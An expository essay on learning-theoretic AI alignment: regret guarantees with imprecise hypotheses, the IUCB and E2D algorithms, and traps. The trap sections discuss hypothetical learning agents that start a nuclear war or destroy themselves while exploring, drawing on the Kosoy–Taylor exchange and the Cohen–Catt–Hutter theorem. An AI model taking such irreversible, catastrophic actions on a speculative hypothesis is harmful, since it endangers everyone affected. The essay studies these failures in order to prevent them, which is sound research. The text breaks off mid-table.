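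In a numerical version of Matolcsi's story about the stove, a burn adds 0.3 to the agent's loss and leaving the stove alone adds nothing. The agent knows both facts. Everything else, such as the weather, adds between 0 and 0.7 per turn, and the agent's hypothesis leaves that amount open. The lowest loss the agent can guarantee is therefore 0.7 per turn. An agent could keep a running total, adding 0.7 on each turn when these other losses are zero. Whenever the total is at least 0.3, it touches the stove and subtracts 0.3. Its loss always averages at most 0.7 per turn, so it has no regret. If it rains every day, the agent never touches the stove. If half the days are sunny, it adds 0.35 per turn on average, which is enough for a burn on nearly every turn.

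Nobody would program such an account, but the guarantee doesn't distinguish this agent from a sensible one, even though both know that the stove burns.

A problem this small allows a stricter standard, the regret used in *adversarial bandits*, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, given the actual observations. By that measure, the agent with the account loses about 0.3 more per turn than it should, and standard algorithms such as Exp3 avoid this in the long run. Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3 also solves imprecise bandits with finitely many actions. But this standard covers only what another action would have earned on the same turn, and treats later observations as fixed. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that regret against the best choice in hindsight can be exponential in the length of an episode when actions affect what happens later. They accept the weaker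 standard because it avoids this.

### Matolcsi's attempt to remove the slack

Matolcsi considers adding a hypothesis for each of many values of c, under which the stove always burns and all other losses average at most c per turn. In the numerical example, the hypothesis with c = 0.35 fits a world where half the days are sunny, and the lowest loss an agent can guarantee under it is 0.35. An agent that touches the stove on every turn loses 0.65, so it can no longer attribute all of its loss to the weather.

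This looks like the obvious repair, and it was the best idea Matolcsi had heard, but it is hard to specify which turns to average over. One hypothesis could be that every 100 turns include at least 35 good observations. But if good and bad spells alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, the bad spells eventually outlast any fixed window, which refutes every hypothesis of this kind. Yet at any late time, at least about a third of all days so far have been sunny, which is still far from the worst case. The agent with the account is then free to touch the stove on about 78% of turns.

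The only other option Matolcsi sees is a hypothesis that limits the total discounted loss over the agent's whole life. Such a hypothesis would have to include the discount rate, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow, for the reason the golden stove example illustrated.

He still sees some use for imprecise hypotheses, since one that explained most of the good luck would keep the agent off the stove. But the agent would need fairly detailed hypotheses about the rest of the world just to act on one simple fact about stoves, which brings back part of the original problem. The Morse-code promises can also still work. An adversary free enough to spell out messages could have produced more losses instead, so the agent may conclude that something forces the messages and also forces the promises to come true.

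### IUCB: optimism between hypotheses and caution within them

All of this concerns what a guarantee allows, whereas Kosoy's second reply to Matolcsi was about what a natural algorithm does. Kosoy has since published such an algorithm in the thesis, a UCB-type algorithm for imprecise bandits called IUCB. It applies when each hypothesis fixes certain averages of the outcome and leaves the others open. In one example, residents of a town drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average number of trips is steady but unknown, while the split between the two destinations changes unpredictably each day.

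IUCB works as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the plausible set.
2. For each plausible hypothesis, find the action with the best guaranteed reward. Pick the hypothesis for which this reward is highest.
3. Repeat its best action and keep the average of the outcomes.
4. Stop when the average conflicts clearly enough with at least one plausible hypothesis. The conflict is measured as the distance by which the hypothesis would have to change to allow that average, and the agent waits until this distance, times the square root of the number of repetitions, passes a threshold.
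5. Discard the hypotheses that are too far from allowing the average, and return to step 2.

The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything the hypothesis leaves open. This works for much the same reason as in UCRL2. If the average outcome stays compatible with the hypothesis the agent is following, the reward can't fall far below what that hypothesis guarantees. The true hypothesis, if it is still in the set, doesn't guarantee more. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret after N rounds is at most of order

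(R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √N

plus a term that doesn't grow with N. Here D is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses and W is the number of independent conditions each one imposes. R measures how large the hypotheses' parameters are. S, which Kosoy calls the sine, depends on the angle at which the conditions cut the boundary of the possible outcomes. At a shallow angle, an average that almost satisfies the conditions can be far from any outcome that really does, so the agent needs more data.

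A stove with unpredictable weather fits this scheme well. Each outcome consists of the weather followed by a burn or no burn, and each hypothesis fixes the chance of a burn in each kind of weather but not the weather itself. For hypotheses like these, which fix conditional probabilities, Kosoy shows that S = 1 and that R is at most four times the number of stages in an outcome, so at most 8 here. The theorem is still weak in practice, because with R = 8 and two unknown burn probabilities, one for sunshine and one for rain, its bound stays above the largest possible regret for tens of billions of rounds.

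Unlike the agent with the account, IUCB would keep repeating a fixed action, and an outcome that is merely better than the worst case gives it no reason to switch. Because the set of plausible hypotheses only shrinks, once none of them has touching the stove as its best action, IUCB never touches it again, whatever the weather. This is the earlier proposition about harmful actions, with the best guaranteed reward in place of the highest expected reward. As with other fixed tests, there is a small risk that IUCB has permanently ruled out the true hypothesis.

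The conditions in these hypotheses have to be equations. A hypothesis that says only that touching the stove gives a reward of at most 0.1 is an inequality, and Kosoy reports that simple examples of this kind often have poor regret bounds when the reward is the only feedback. This restriction matters because "at most" is a natural way to state a partial fact. The thesis gets around it in some cases by recording the reward together with its square and higher powers, so that a hypothesis can state an equation linking their averages without fixing the average reward itself. Sets of distributions are the simplest objects in infra-Bayesianism, and the post *linear infra bayesian bandits* leaves open the extension to more general ones.

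### A version that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy's thesis doesn't say how long IUCB takes to compute its choices. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that is fast for one special case, in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball in some number of dimensions and the reward is linear.

Their first version uses an ellipsoid that starts small and grows to describe what the adversary can do. The agent assumes that an action can only lead to average outcomes inside the ellipsoid, and plays the action with the best worst case among those. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some action, the agent plays that action first, since it has no information about it. The agent repeats the chosen action for a block of fixed length and then averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume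 by at least a constant factor, so only logarithmically many enlargements are possible, and in all other blocks the agent gets nearly what it predicted. With blocks of T^(2/3) rounds, the regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

The second version reduces the regret to √T, an improvement Kosoy and Pathak credit to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. The agent now considers every possible outcome but adds a penalty to those unlike anything it has seen, so that they count less in the worst case. It checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the surprise is large enough, which may take only a few rounds. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

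In both versions, an action's score can fall but never rise, because the agent only adds to what it thinks the adversary can do. Good luck therefore can't make the stove look better. The agent might still go back to it if bad outcomes lower the other actions' scores below the stove's.

Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. In most of Kosoy and Pathak's hard cases, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. They also construct a case where learning is hard even though finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy.

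### Learning from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy treat a much wider range of problems. Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions or E2D, also keeps a set of unrefuted hypotheses, but it does not simply follow the most promising one. In each round it does the following:

1. Get a current best estimate of what each action leads to.
2. Choose probabilities for the actions so that, if a hypothesis close to the estimate is true, the agent falls as little as possible short of what that hypothesis guarantees.
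3. Draw an action from these probabilities and observe the outcome.
4. Drop every hypothesis from which the estimates have, in total, strayed too far.

Hypotheses far from the estimate matter less in step 2, since the agent will soon learn from its actions whether they are wrong. Distance is also one-sided, in that an estimate is close to a hypothesis if the hypothesis allows something like it, even if the hypothesis also allows much else. Allowing for good luck therefore never counts against a hypothesis.

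The estimates come from a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when those odds fall outside what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept straying from a true hypothesis, its bettor would grow richer without limit. The fixed total makes that impossible, so the odds can't stray for long. With a thousand hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the total error stays below about 12, however many rounds there are.

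Imprecise hypotheses require an additional, pessimistic bettor, which always bets that the reward will be lower than predicted. Suppose a hypothesis correctly puts an action's average reward at 0.7 or more, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. Since 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, its bettor doesn't bet against the prediction, and the agent would keep earning less than predicted on average. The pessimistic bettor keeps the total overestimate to the order of √T, or about 470 over 10,000 rounds at the same failure probability.

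For the linear bandits of the thesis, E2D lowers the dependence on the dimension from D² to D. For problems with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, its regret is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by other researchers grew like T^(2/3) but depended less on the number of states. With ten states and ten actions, and after adjusting for the two results' different reward scales, the new bound is better only after about 100 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy don't claim that E2D is practical to compute.

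The proposition on harmful actions doesn't cover E2D, which, like CROP, may give some probability to an action that no hypothesis recommends, because the result would distinguish between hypotheses. Of the algorithms here, only those that follow an optimistic hypothesis have both a regret bound for imprecise hypotheses and a reason to avoid harmful actions.

### Two observations and two actions

Kosoy's claim about UCB-style algorithms also requires that the optimal policy the agent follows be a reasonable one. To show why, Kosoy gives an example with two observations, p and q, and two actions, a and b. Observing q incurs a loss of 1 and taking action b incurs a loss of 0.1, while p and a incur none. One can think of p as sunshine, q as rain and b as touching the stove.

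Under total ignorance, the hypothesis that allows any observation at any time, the adversary can send q on every turn, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 1 per turn. The policy "always a" achieves 1, and so does "b on the turn after p, otherwise a". To make the second policy incur an extra loss of 0.1, the adversary would first have to send p and give up a loss of 1, which would lower the total loss. Both policies are therefore optimal.

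| Policy | Loss per turn if p never comes | Loss per turn if p comes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | 0.50 |
| b on the turn after p | 1 | 0.55 |
| b for ten turns after every p | 1 | 0.60 |
| always b | 1.1 | 0.60 |

The third policy is the most extreme example. Ten uses of b together lose no more than a single p saves, so this policy is also optimal, even though it plays b on 99.9% of turns when p comes half the time. "Always b" isn't optimal, since it loses 1.1 in the worst case. A policy that played b forever after a single p would also fail for a patient agent, because the adversary would give up 1 once to gain 0.1 on every later turn.

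IUCB avoids this difficulty by treating each turn as a separate round. Within one round, a loses at most 1 and b at most 1.1, so a is the only optimal action. The ties appear once policies can depend on the past. But an agent that treats turns separately can't represent the possibility that an action today changes tomorrow's weather.

### Robustly optimal policies

Kosoy's first repair was to add noise. A policy is *robustly optimal* for a hypothesis if it is a limit of policies that are optimal in a slightly noisy environment, as the noise goes to zero. Game theorists use the same device when they require a strategy to remain sensible if the opponent occasionally makes a mistake (a "trembling hand"). Suppose noise produces a p on 1% of turns, whatever the adversary does. In the worst case, "always a" then loses 0.99 per turn and "b on the turn after p" loses 0.991. This breaks the tie, and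 "always a" is the only robustly optimal policy under total ignorance.

Kosoy proposed to build this into the guarantee by requiring a learning algorithm to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, or for hypotheses that come ever closer to it. This requirement would imply low regret and would be strictly stronger than requiring low regret alone. Kosoy also conjectured that the best policy for a given prior, chosen robustly, would satisfy the requirement whenever any policy could.

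Kosoy then withdrew the requirement, because more than one imprecise hypothesis can be true at once. Suppose that taking b always produces a p on the same turn. The hypothesis that it does is true, and its optimal policy is "always b", at a loss of 0.1 per turn. The hypothesis of total ignorance is also true, as it is in every environment, and its robustly optimal policy is "always a". An agent can't converge to both policies. It can have low regret for both hypotheses, for example by trying b and switching to a for good if a q ever follows. But that policy risks a loss of 1.1 on the first turn, so it isn't strictly optimal under total ignorance.

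A weaker requirement would be that the agent must converge to a robustly optimal policy for some *refinement* of a true hypothesis, meaning a more specific hypothesis that allows fewer environments. This no longer implies low regret, though low regret can be required separately. It also allows the odd policy again. "b on the turn after p" is robustly optimal for the refinement on which taking b right after a p secures another p, while b after a q does nothing. An agent that converges to this policy meets the weaker requirement whether or not the refinement is true. Kosoy was unsure how useful the weaker requirement would be.

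Robust optimality failed here as a condition on guarantees, but it still works as a way to break ties inside an algorithm. An agent that follows total ignorance and breaks ties this way plays a on every turn, with or without sunshine. Planning again after every observation has the same effect in this example, because once a p has arrived, the saving is in the past, and b would now lose 1.1 in the worst case while a would lose 1. So Kosoy's claim about UCB-style agents still holds after the withdrawal, provided that the designer handles ties properly.

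### Actions that do not change the weather

Kosoy also considered replacing total ignorance with the hypothesis that the observations follow some unknown fixed sequence that the agent's actions can't affect. Whatever the sequence, each use of b only adds 0.1 to the loss, so "always a" is the only robustly optimal policy for this hypothesis and all its refinements.

Matolcsi proves something similar for precise hypotheses. Suppose that under every hypothesis, actions don't affect observations, and that at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations nonzero probability. Then the policy with the best average result under the prior never takes an action that is worse than some other action no matter what is observed. The one-line proof is that replacing the worse action always lowers the expected loss. He doesn't find the result very impressive, because it may fail once the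 class includes hypotheses under which actions do affect observations. An agent needs such hypotheses to learn about stoves, because a burn is an observation that depends on what the agent did.

In the usual formalism, the adversary sees the agent's actions and can respond to them. Describing an adversary who can't requires limiting what the adversary observes, and Kosoy wasn't sure that the robustness requirement would then be consistent. It might be if the agent could toss coins that the adversary is assumed never to see. But that assumption makes it hard to describe situations like Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains, yet agents who take only the closed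 box end up richer.

If it is right to leave the thousand dollars, a general ban on actions that are worse than an alternative whatever happens would be a mistake. Kosoy suggested that sufficiently advanced agents in large populations may even be meant to reason this way, by treating their own choice as determining what similar agents do. In that case, one could not and should not require them to avoid such actions.

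### Whether anyone ever finishes learning about the stove

Kosoy tentatively concluded from this that an agent with a rich prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it never quite finishes learning that the stove always burns. It has to keep looking for good effects, which could come about through ordinary causes or through the kind of link between prediction and choice in Newcomb's problem. The only exception is an agent with a perfect model of its environment. Nothing surprises that agent, so it won't touch the stove out of pleasant surprise.

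Matolcsi can accept most of this, because he objects to the guarantee switching off when conditions are good, not to exploration itself. Exploration also permits much less harm than slack does. In the example where p comes half the time, UCB1 would try b about 3,300 times in the first million turns, losing about 330 in total, and would try it less and less often. "B on the turn after p" loses about 50,000 over the same period and never improves, yet the worst-case guarantee allows it.

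Rich priors therefore explain why a good agent might return to the stove now and then, but not why it should be free to return whenever the sun comes out. Kosoy had asked for a natural formal requirement, stronger than low regret, that would rule out touching the stove. None of the proposals in the exchange provided one.

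## When a plausible hypothesis favours an irreversible act

A burn lowers the agent's reward, but the hand heals, and the burn is evidence against the hypothesis that led the agent to touch the stove. If an act can't be undone, the agent learns that the hypothesis was false only when it can no longer use that knowledge.

Kosoy argued about such cases with Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, in the comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, the precursor of *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. The agenda aims to define intelligence through regret bounds, but traps prevent any policy from having vanishing regret in every computable environment. Kosoy tentatively explained humanity's survival so far by suggesting that our environment is fairly favourable. Kosoy argued that a single person or small group can hardly push everyone into a trap, that large numbers of people rarely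 try the same unusual policy at once, and that no gene has destroyed all life on Earth in billions of years of evolution.

Taylor thought that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by trial and error. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. She argued that fully exploring our present situation would include starting nuclear wars to test theories about nuclear winter. Kosoy replied that a learning agent doesn't have to try what it already knows to be bad. Posterior sampling, for example, only follows policies that are optimal in some environment the agent still believes possible.

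Taylor then asked about an agent that isn't sure whether nuclear war is good. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to this, perhaps because a war would get rid of other destructive technologies for a long time. A posterior sampler would then start a war with probability 5% in every epoch.

### What three rules do with a 5% chance

To compare the rules, let total reward lie between 0 and 1. Peace is worth 0.5 whichever hypothesis is true. War is worth 1 if the hypothesis that favours it is true, and 0 otherwise. While there is peace, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent's beliefs don't change.

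The chance that a posterior sampler has started a war after n epochs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 51% after 14 epochs and 99.4% after 100.

An optimist starts the war in the first epoch, because the hypothesis favouring war predicts 1 and the other predicts 0.5. As with the Morse-code promises, a plausibility test based on likelihood alone wouldn't prevent this, even if the agent had given the hypothesis a prior probability of one in a billion. A test that also used the prior, and dropped hypotheses less than 1% as probable as the leading one, would still keep this hypothesis, which is 5/95, or about 5.3%, as probable as the leading one.

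A Bayes-optimal agent, which picks the policy with the best average result over its hypotheses, compares the possible gain G with the possible loss L. It starts a war only if

0.05 · G > 0.95 · L, that is, if G > 19 · L.

Here both are 0.5, so the agent stays at peace. If a bad war means a reward of 0 forever, a gain could justify war only if peace were worth less than 0.05. The agent may require an even larger gain if it expects to learn more about war by other means, because if it waits, it can still go to war later.

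| Rule | What decides | Chance of war in epoch 1 | Chance of war by epoch 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | probability of the hypothesis | 5% | 51% |
| Optimism | its promise, if it passes the test | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes-optimal | gain against 19 times the loss | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules don't depend on the loss from a bad war. If a good war were worth only 0.51, the sampler and the optimist would behave as before. This is tolerable when mistakes can be repaired, since the loss lasts only until the agent chooses again.

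Taylor therefore preferred something closer to the Bayes-optimal agent, which she expected to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes given what it knows. Kosoy objected that exact Bayes-optimal planning is intractable even for a few hypotheses that are each a small MDP, and that such an agent can be paralysed by what Kosoy called Bayesian paranoia. If it thinks that lifting its left arm might well send it to Hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

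### Knowledge that arrives before the trap

Kosoy answered the war example by saying that the agent should know better by the time it can start a war, because each new layer of reality is safe to explore once the agent has studied the earlier ones. She described a sequence of learning algorithms, each more powerful than the last, such as evolution, humanity and individual people. The first algorithm falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀, and it runs for a time T₀ short enough that ε₀T₀ is much less than 1. At one trap per million years, for example, it could run for 10,000 years at a risk of about 1%. The second algorithm starts with everything the first observed, so it also has a low rate of falling into traps, and the same reasoning applies to each later algorithm.

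How much this helps depends on when the evidence arrives. Suppose each epoch of peace brings evidence, say from smaller wars, that halves the odds of the hypothesis in favour of nuclear war. If the agent could start a nuclear war from the beginning, a posterior sampler would have about a 10% chance of ever doing so, with half of that chance in the first epoch. If ten epochs of evidence came first, the chance would be about one in 10,000. An optimist that drops hypotheses once their likelihood falls below 1% of the highest would start the war at once if it could act from the beginning. After ten epochs of evidence it would never start one, because seven halvings are enough to rule the hypothesis out, so in that case it would be safer than the posterior sampler.

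Taylor found this interesting to formalise, but she didn't expect our world to be of this kind and objected to treating algorithms that need such a world as safe to run. Kosoy herself saw a problem with assuming that knowledge comes before danger, because the assumption concerns the whole prior rather than any single environment and may only mean that the prior is learnable. She also pointed out that the CFC case is weak evidence on either side, since CFCs don't allow a small group to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, people acted only once some damage was apparent. People can't wait for damage when they have to handle a danger correctly the first time.

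### A prior fixed by an equation

In Kosoy's second, less conventional reply, the agent starts with a policy that suits the more probable hypothesis, on which war is bad. This policy loses a lot of value if the pro-war hypothesis is true. Kosoy suggested that the agent would therefore presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis, or strongly reduce its probability, and continue with the other. The agent would then doubt a hypothesis because it would do badly if that hypothesis were true, which isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false.

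She then proposed an equation for a prior with this property. In slightly simplified notation it reads

ξ(μ) = (1/Z) · ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · R(μ, ξ))

Here μ is a hypothesis, ξ₀ is an ordinary prior that gives no hypothesis extra weight for making low regret easier to achieve, and ξ is the prior the agent uses. R(μ, ξ) is the regret, if μ is true, of the policy with the best average result under ξ, perturbed a little so that it sometimes errs. The number β sets how strongly regret counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0, ξ is just ξ₀. Since ξ appears on both sides of the equation, it can't be computed directly from the right-hand side. A solution is a *fixed point*, a prior that stays the same when one finds its best policy and reweights the hypotheses by that policy's regret. Kosoy compared this to an equilibrium of a cooperative game in which one player chooses the environment,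 the other chooses the policy, and both want the regret to be low.

In the war example without the perturbation and with β = 10, an agent whose policy is to keep the peace has a regret of 0 when war is bad and 0.5 when war is good. The odds that war is good fall from 1/19 to (1/19) · e⁻⁵, so the probability drops from 5% to about 0.04%. Peace is still the best policy under these beliefs, so this is a solution. A posterior sampler using these beliefs would have about a 0.5% chance of starting a war within 14 epochs.

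But the equation has another solution, in which the agent's policy is to start the war. The agent's regret is then 0 if war is good and 0.5 if war is bad. This raises the odds that war is good to (1/19) · e⁵, a probability of about 89%, and under these beliefs war is the best policy. Solutions like this exist whenever β is above about 5.9. Kosoy had mentioned that one might keep only the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on. That would rule out the war solution here, since its expected regret is about 0.057, compared with 0.0002 for the peaceful one.

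It wouldn't settle the case of the two buttons, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell, which Kosoy also raised in this discussion. With even starting odds and β = 10, the equation makes an agent that intends to press left more than 99.99% certain that Heaven is on the left. If the agent intends to press right, it is equally certain that Heaven is on the right. Both solutions have the same tiny expected regret, and neither depends on where Heaven is.

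Taylor called the proposal "a hack" because the agent would assume that the world is magically good to it, when it should expect the world to be good in the specific ways that follow from how the world works. She compared this to assuming that things end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. The button example seems to support her. The equation lowers the probability of worlds in which the agent can't do well, but it doesn't distinguish a world that is really forgiving from one that merely suits what the agent was going to do anyway.

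Taylor didn't want to rule out either button. She thought the buttons showed that one should give up the goal of doing well in every environment, at least for decisions that steer a whole civilisation.

### Why many mistakes can be repaired

In place of the equation, Taylor listed features of our universe that make many traps avoidable. Several come from physics. The laws are the same everywhere and at all times, so what the agent learns in one place holds in another. They are also local, and most effects of a local action fade after a while, for instance into heat. Effects that don't fade entirely often matter only in aggregate. An earthquake has many immediate consequences, but in the long run what matters is how much it disrupted work and harmed people's health. Where a small change does have large and predictable effects, as in a computer, somebody has usually built and maintained the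 system, so at least some agents can understand how it works.

Other features concern the agent's surroundings and origins. Many copies of an agent can try different things, and the successful ones can take over the resources of those that failed. Small things often resemble large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. Neighbours who share the agent's interests will mostly help it, as parents do when they make a house safe for a child. Finally, evolution or an engineer gave the agent a prior that was expected to work.

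Kosoy found the list reasonable overall. The points about locality, fading effects and multiple agents seemed to her to mean that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. She thought one might measure that power by how far a policy departs from some baseline. Physics on a human scale isn't strictly reversible, but it may be close enough with a reliable source of energy like the sun. One could also allow irreversible changes confined to a small part of a large space.

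The qualification about optimisation power is important because an agent that follows the optimal policy of a far-fetched hypothesis may depart from any baseline as far as its actions allow. The effects of a nuclear war would be neither local nor short-lived. Taylor offered the list as a starting point and said she had no elegant theory yet.

Kosoy also borrowed an idea from mathematics. Anyone who knows an *analytic* function, such as the sine, on a small interval can in principle work out its values everywhere else. This doesn't work for a computer program with an "if" clause, which can behave one way a thousand times and differently the next. If the world were more like an analytic function, studying a safe part of it could reveal the dangers in the rest.

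### Why UCRL2's regret bound is empty when there is a trap

UCRL2's regret bound is proportional to the diameter D. If the agent can't leave Hell, D is infinite and so is the bound. Regret after T steps can't exceed T anyway, since the agent loses at most 1 per step, so an infinite bound adds no information. The bound is also infinite if the agent never goes near the trap, or if the only thing it can't undo is going through a one-way door into a better room.

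A different proof wouldn't help, because, as the two buttons showed, no policy can keep its regret low in both environments.

The proof for UCRL2 fails at the step that bounds the loss from an error about where an action leads by D. Suppose UCRL2 has pressed the wrong button and landed in Hell. However often it tries the actions available there, its margins never shrink to zero, so the plausible set always contains an MDP in which some action leads out with a small probability. UCRL2 ranks MDPs by long-run average reward, and a small chance of escape at each step gives the same average over unlimited time as a large one. The highest average reward in the plausible set therefore stays at Heaven's level forever, while the agent receives nothing.

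If the trap isn't quite permanent, the bound is finite but hardly more useful. Suppose the agent had a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving either Heaven or Hell and choosing a button again. D would then be about a million. With three states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the bound would exceed T for roughly the first 9 × 10¹⁷ steps.

Low regret also does not always mean that the agent is safe. Kosoy gave a variant in which a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven. Because this is a single environment in which every policy has an even chance of Hell, pressing either button has zero regret. Whether the buttons count as a trap depends on whether one attributes the uncertainty to the agent's ignorance or to the world, although the agent's prospects are the same in both cases.

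Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps are well known to fall into traps when there are any. They show that agents designed to meet a much weaker requirement also fall into traps.

### Curiosity and the asymptotically optimal agent

The weaker requirement lets the agent make any mistakes it likes at first, as long as it eventually does as well as is still possible from where it is. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward from history h onwards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V(h) be what the agent's own policy can expect. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

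V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this difference over time goes to zero. The computable environments are all those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any accuracy, whether or not they have traps or finitely many states.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment contains no Heaven, by which they mean that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step from some point on. They add that the result applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without this assumption.

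The theorem applies to events of any kind. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up from which a fixed plan of finite length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability above zero. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world an agent that cannot destroy itself can do very little. They point out that, as mental hospitals know, a patient can use even a pen for self-harm. If the event is a nuclear war, the agent either starts one or loses every recurring opportunity to do so. The event doesn't have to affect the agent's own reward, so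 the theorem also covers the ruin of a bystander.

The proof first shows that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it touches a stove exactly a thousand times, although it keeps passing the stove. Compare the true environment with a second one that is identical until the 1,001st touch, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The second environment is also computable, since it needs only the program for the first, a counter and an "if" statement. The agent never makes that touch, so its experiences are the same in both. But in the second environment one more touch would always be worth 1, while the agent's value V stays below 1 by some margin because there is no Heaven in what it experiences. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

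The argument extends to a plan of m steps by induction. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it has infinitely many chances to take the last one, and by the same comparison it must take infinitely many of them.

If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, this bound falls to one half after 693 attempts and to 1% after about 4,600.

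The environments in this proof are similar to the golden stove, which pays out after a thousand burns. A similar stove could pay out after any other number of burns, and the class of all computable environments contains every such stove. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier proposition about harmful actions. An agent avoids an act that no plausible hypothesis favours, but a class this large contains a hypothesis in favour of every act, and an agent that has to do well whichever hypothesis is true can never ignore them all. If environments behaved like analytic functions, whose values on a small interval determine the rest, they could not count burns and change their behaviour after a set number.

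### What the theorem covers

The posterior sampler of Leike and colleagues, which keeps each hypothesis for a growing number of steps, is weakly asymptotically optimal. For such agents, the theorem gives a slightly weaker result, that either the event happens or the opportunities for it come to take up a vanishing share of the time. Agents that follow the hypothesis promising the most reward may not be weakly asymptotically optimal. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism is known to give weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments, and UCB-style exploration has no obvious extension to environments without a finite set of states. The theorem does not cover an optimistic agent with a short list of hypotheses, none of which favours war.

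The theorem also gives no time limit. If an agent repeated a dangerous act as rarely as UCB1 returns to the stove in the earlier example, the 693rd attempt would come after about 10⁹⁶ steps. For an act with a small risk per attempt, "with probability 1" may therefore have no practical meaning. But the long delay between attempts doesn't help if one attempt is enough, as with a nuclear war, because UCB1 takes every action once before it does anything else.

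A Bayes-optimal agent escapes because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, with prior probability one half, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step and going back to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that action 1 will always give 0 is 102/103. One more attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent takes action 0 from then on, even if action 1 would start giving 1 at step 150.

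If action 1 never pays, an optimist with all these hypotheses on its list from the start would do much worse. At every step, under some unrefuted hypothesis, action 1 starts to pay right now, so the agent would take action 1 forever and earn nothing.

### Whether real knowledge gets around it

A commenter on Cohen's post about the paper doubted that the result applies to people. They argued that the agent in the theorem has to cope with every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. A person knows that those laws won't change, and so can do as well as possible without exploring so exhaustively. Trying new foods or meeting new people involves some uncertainty, but people usually have a good idea of what to expect.

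Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true environment exists and that one could follow it. But he said the reader is only *pretty sure* about the laws of physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty leave us with the same choice. We either forgo some knowledge, and possibly some good policies with it, or destroy ourselves. In his view, slowing down science in areas where a discovery might be catastrophic would mean choosing safety. The paper also describes how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

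Both seem to be right about different things. The proof works only if the agent has to do well in the environments with the counter, so an agent whose class leaves them out is free to stop exploring. An agent whose class includes them can't stop just because it is pretty sure it isn't in one, since asymptotic optimality applies to every environment in the class, however improbable. The reader is describing something closer to the Bayes-optimal agent, which uses its knowledge to decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk and accepts that it may be wrong forever. That is sensible, but it gives up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

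Another commenter pointed out that toddlers would explore electrical sockets, moving cars and poisonous plants if adults let them, yet they grow up into capable people. They can explore freely because someone else already knows where the traps are. An agent could likewise leave its risky choices to a human adviser, which Kosoy's agenda also compares to children relying on their parents. But she added that this partly hides the difficulty elsewhere, because humanity as a whole had no parents to warn it. Evolution may have supplied some of the warnings through our genes, but she says the recursion has to end somewhere.

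## Changing the rule so that doubt counts against an action

The agents described so far may take an action if just one plausible hypothesis favours it. A designer worried about traps can reverse this rule, so that the agent avoids an action if just one plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm from it. The two rules can lead to opposite behaviour even when they use the same hypotheses and the same plausibility test.

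Kosoy's agent is unsure whether lifting its left arm is safe. Keeping the arm down earns 0.5 per step. Under a hypothesis with probability 0.9, lifting the arm is harmless and lets the agent earn 0.9 per step from then on. Under another, with probability 0.1, lifting it sends the agent to Hell, where it earns 0 per step.

| What the agent goes by | Arm down | Arm up | Choice |
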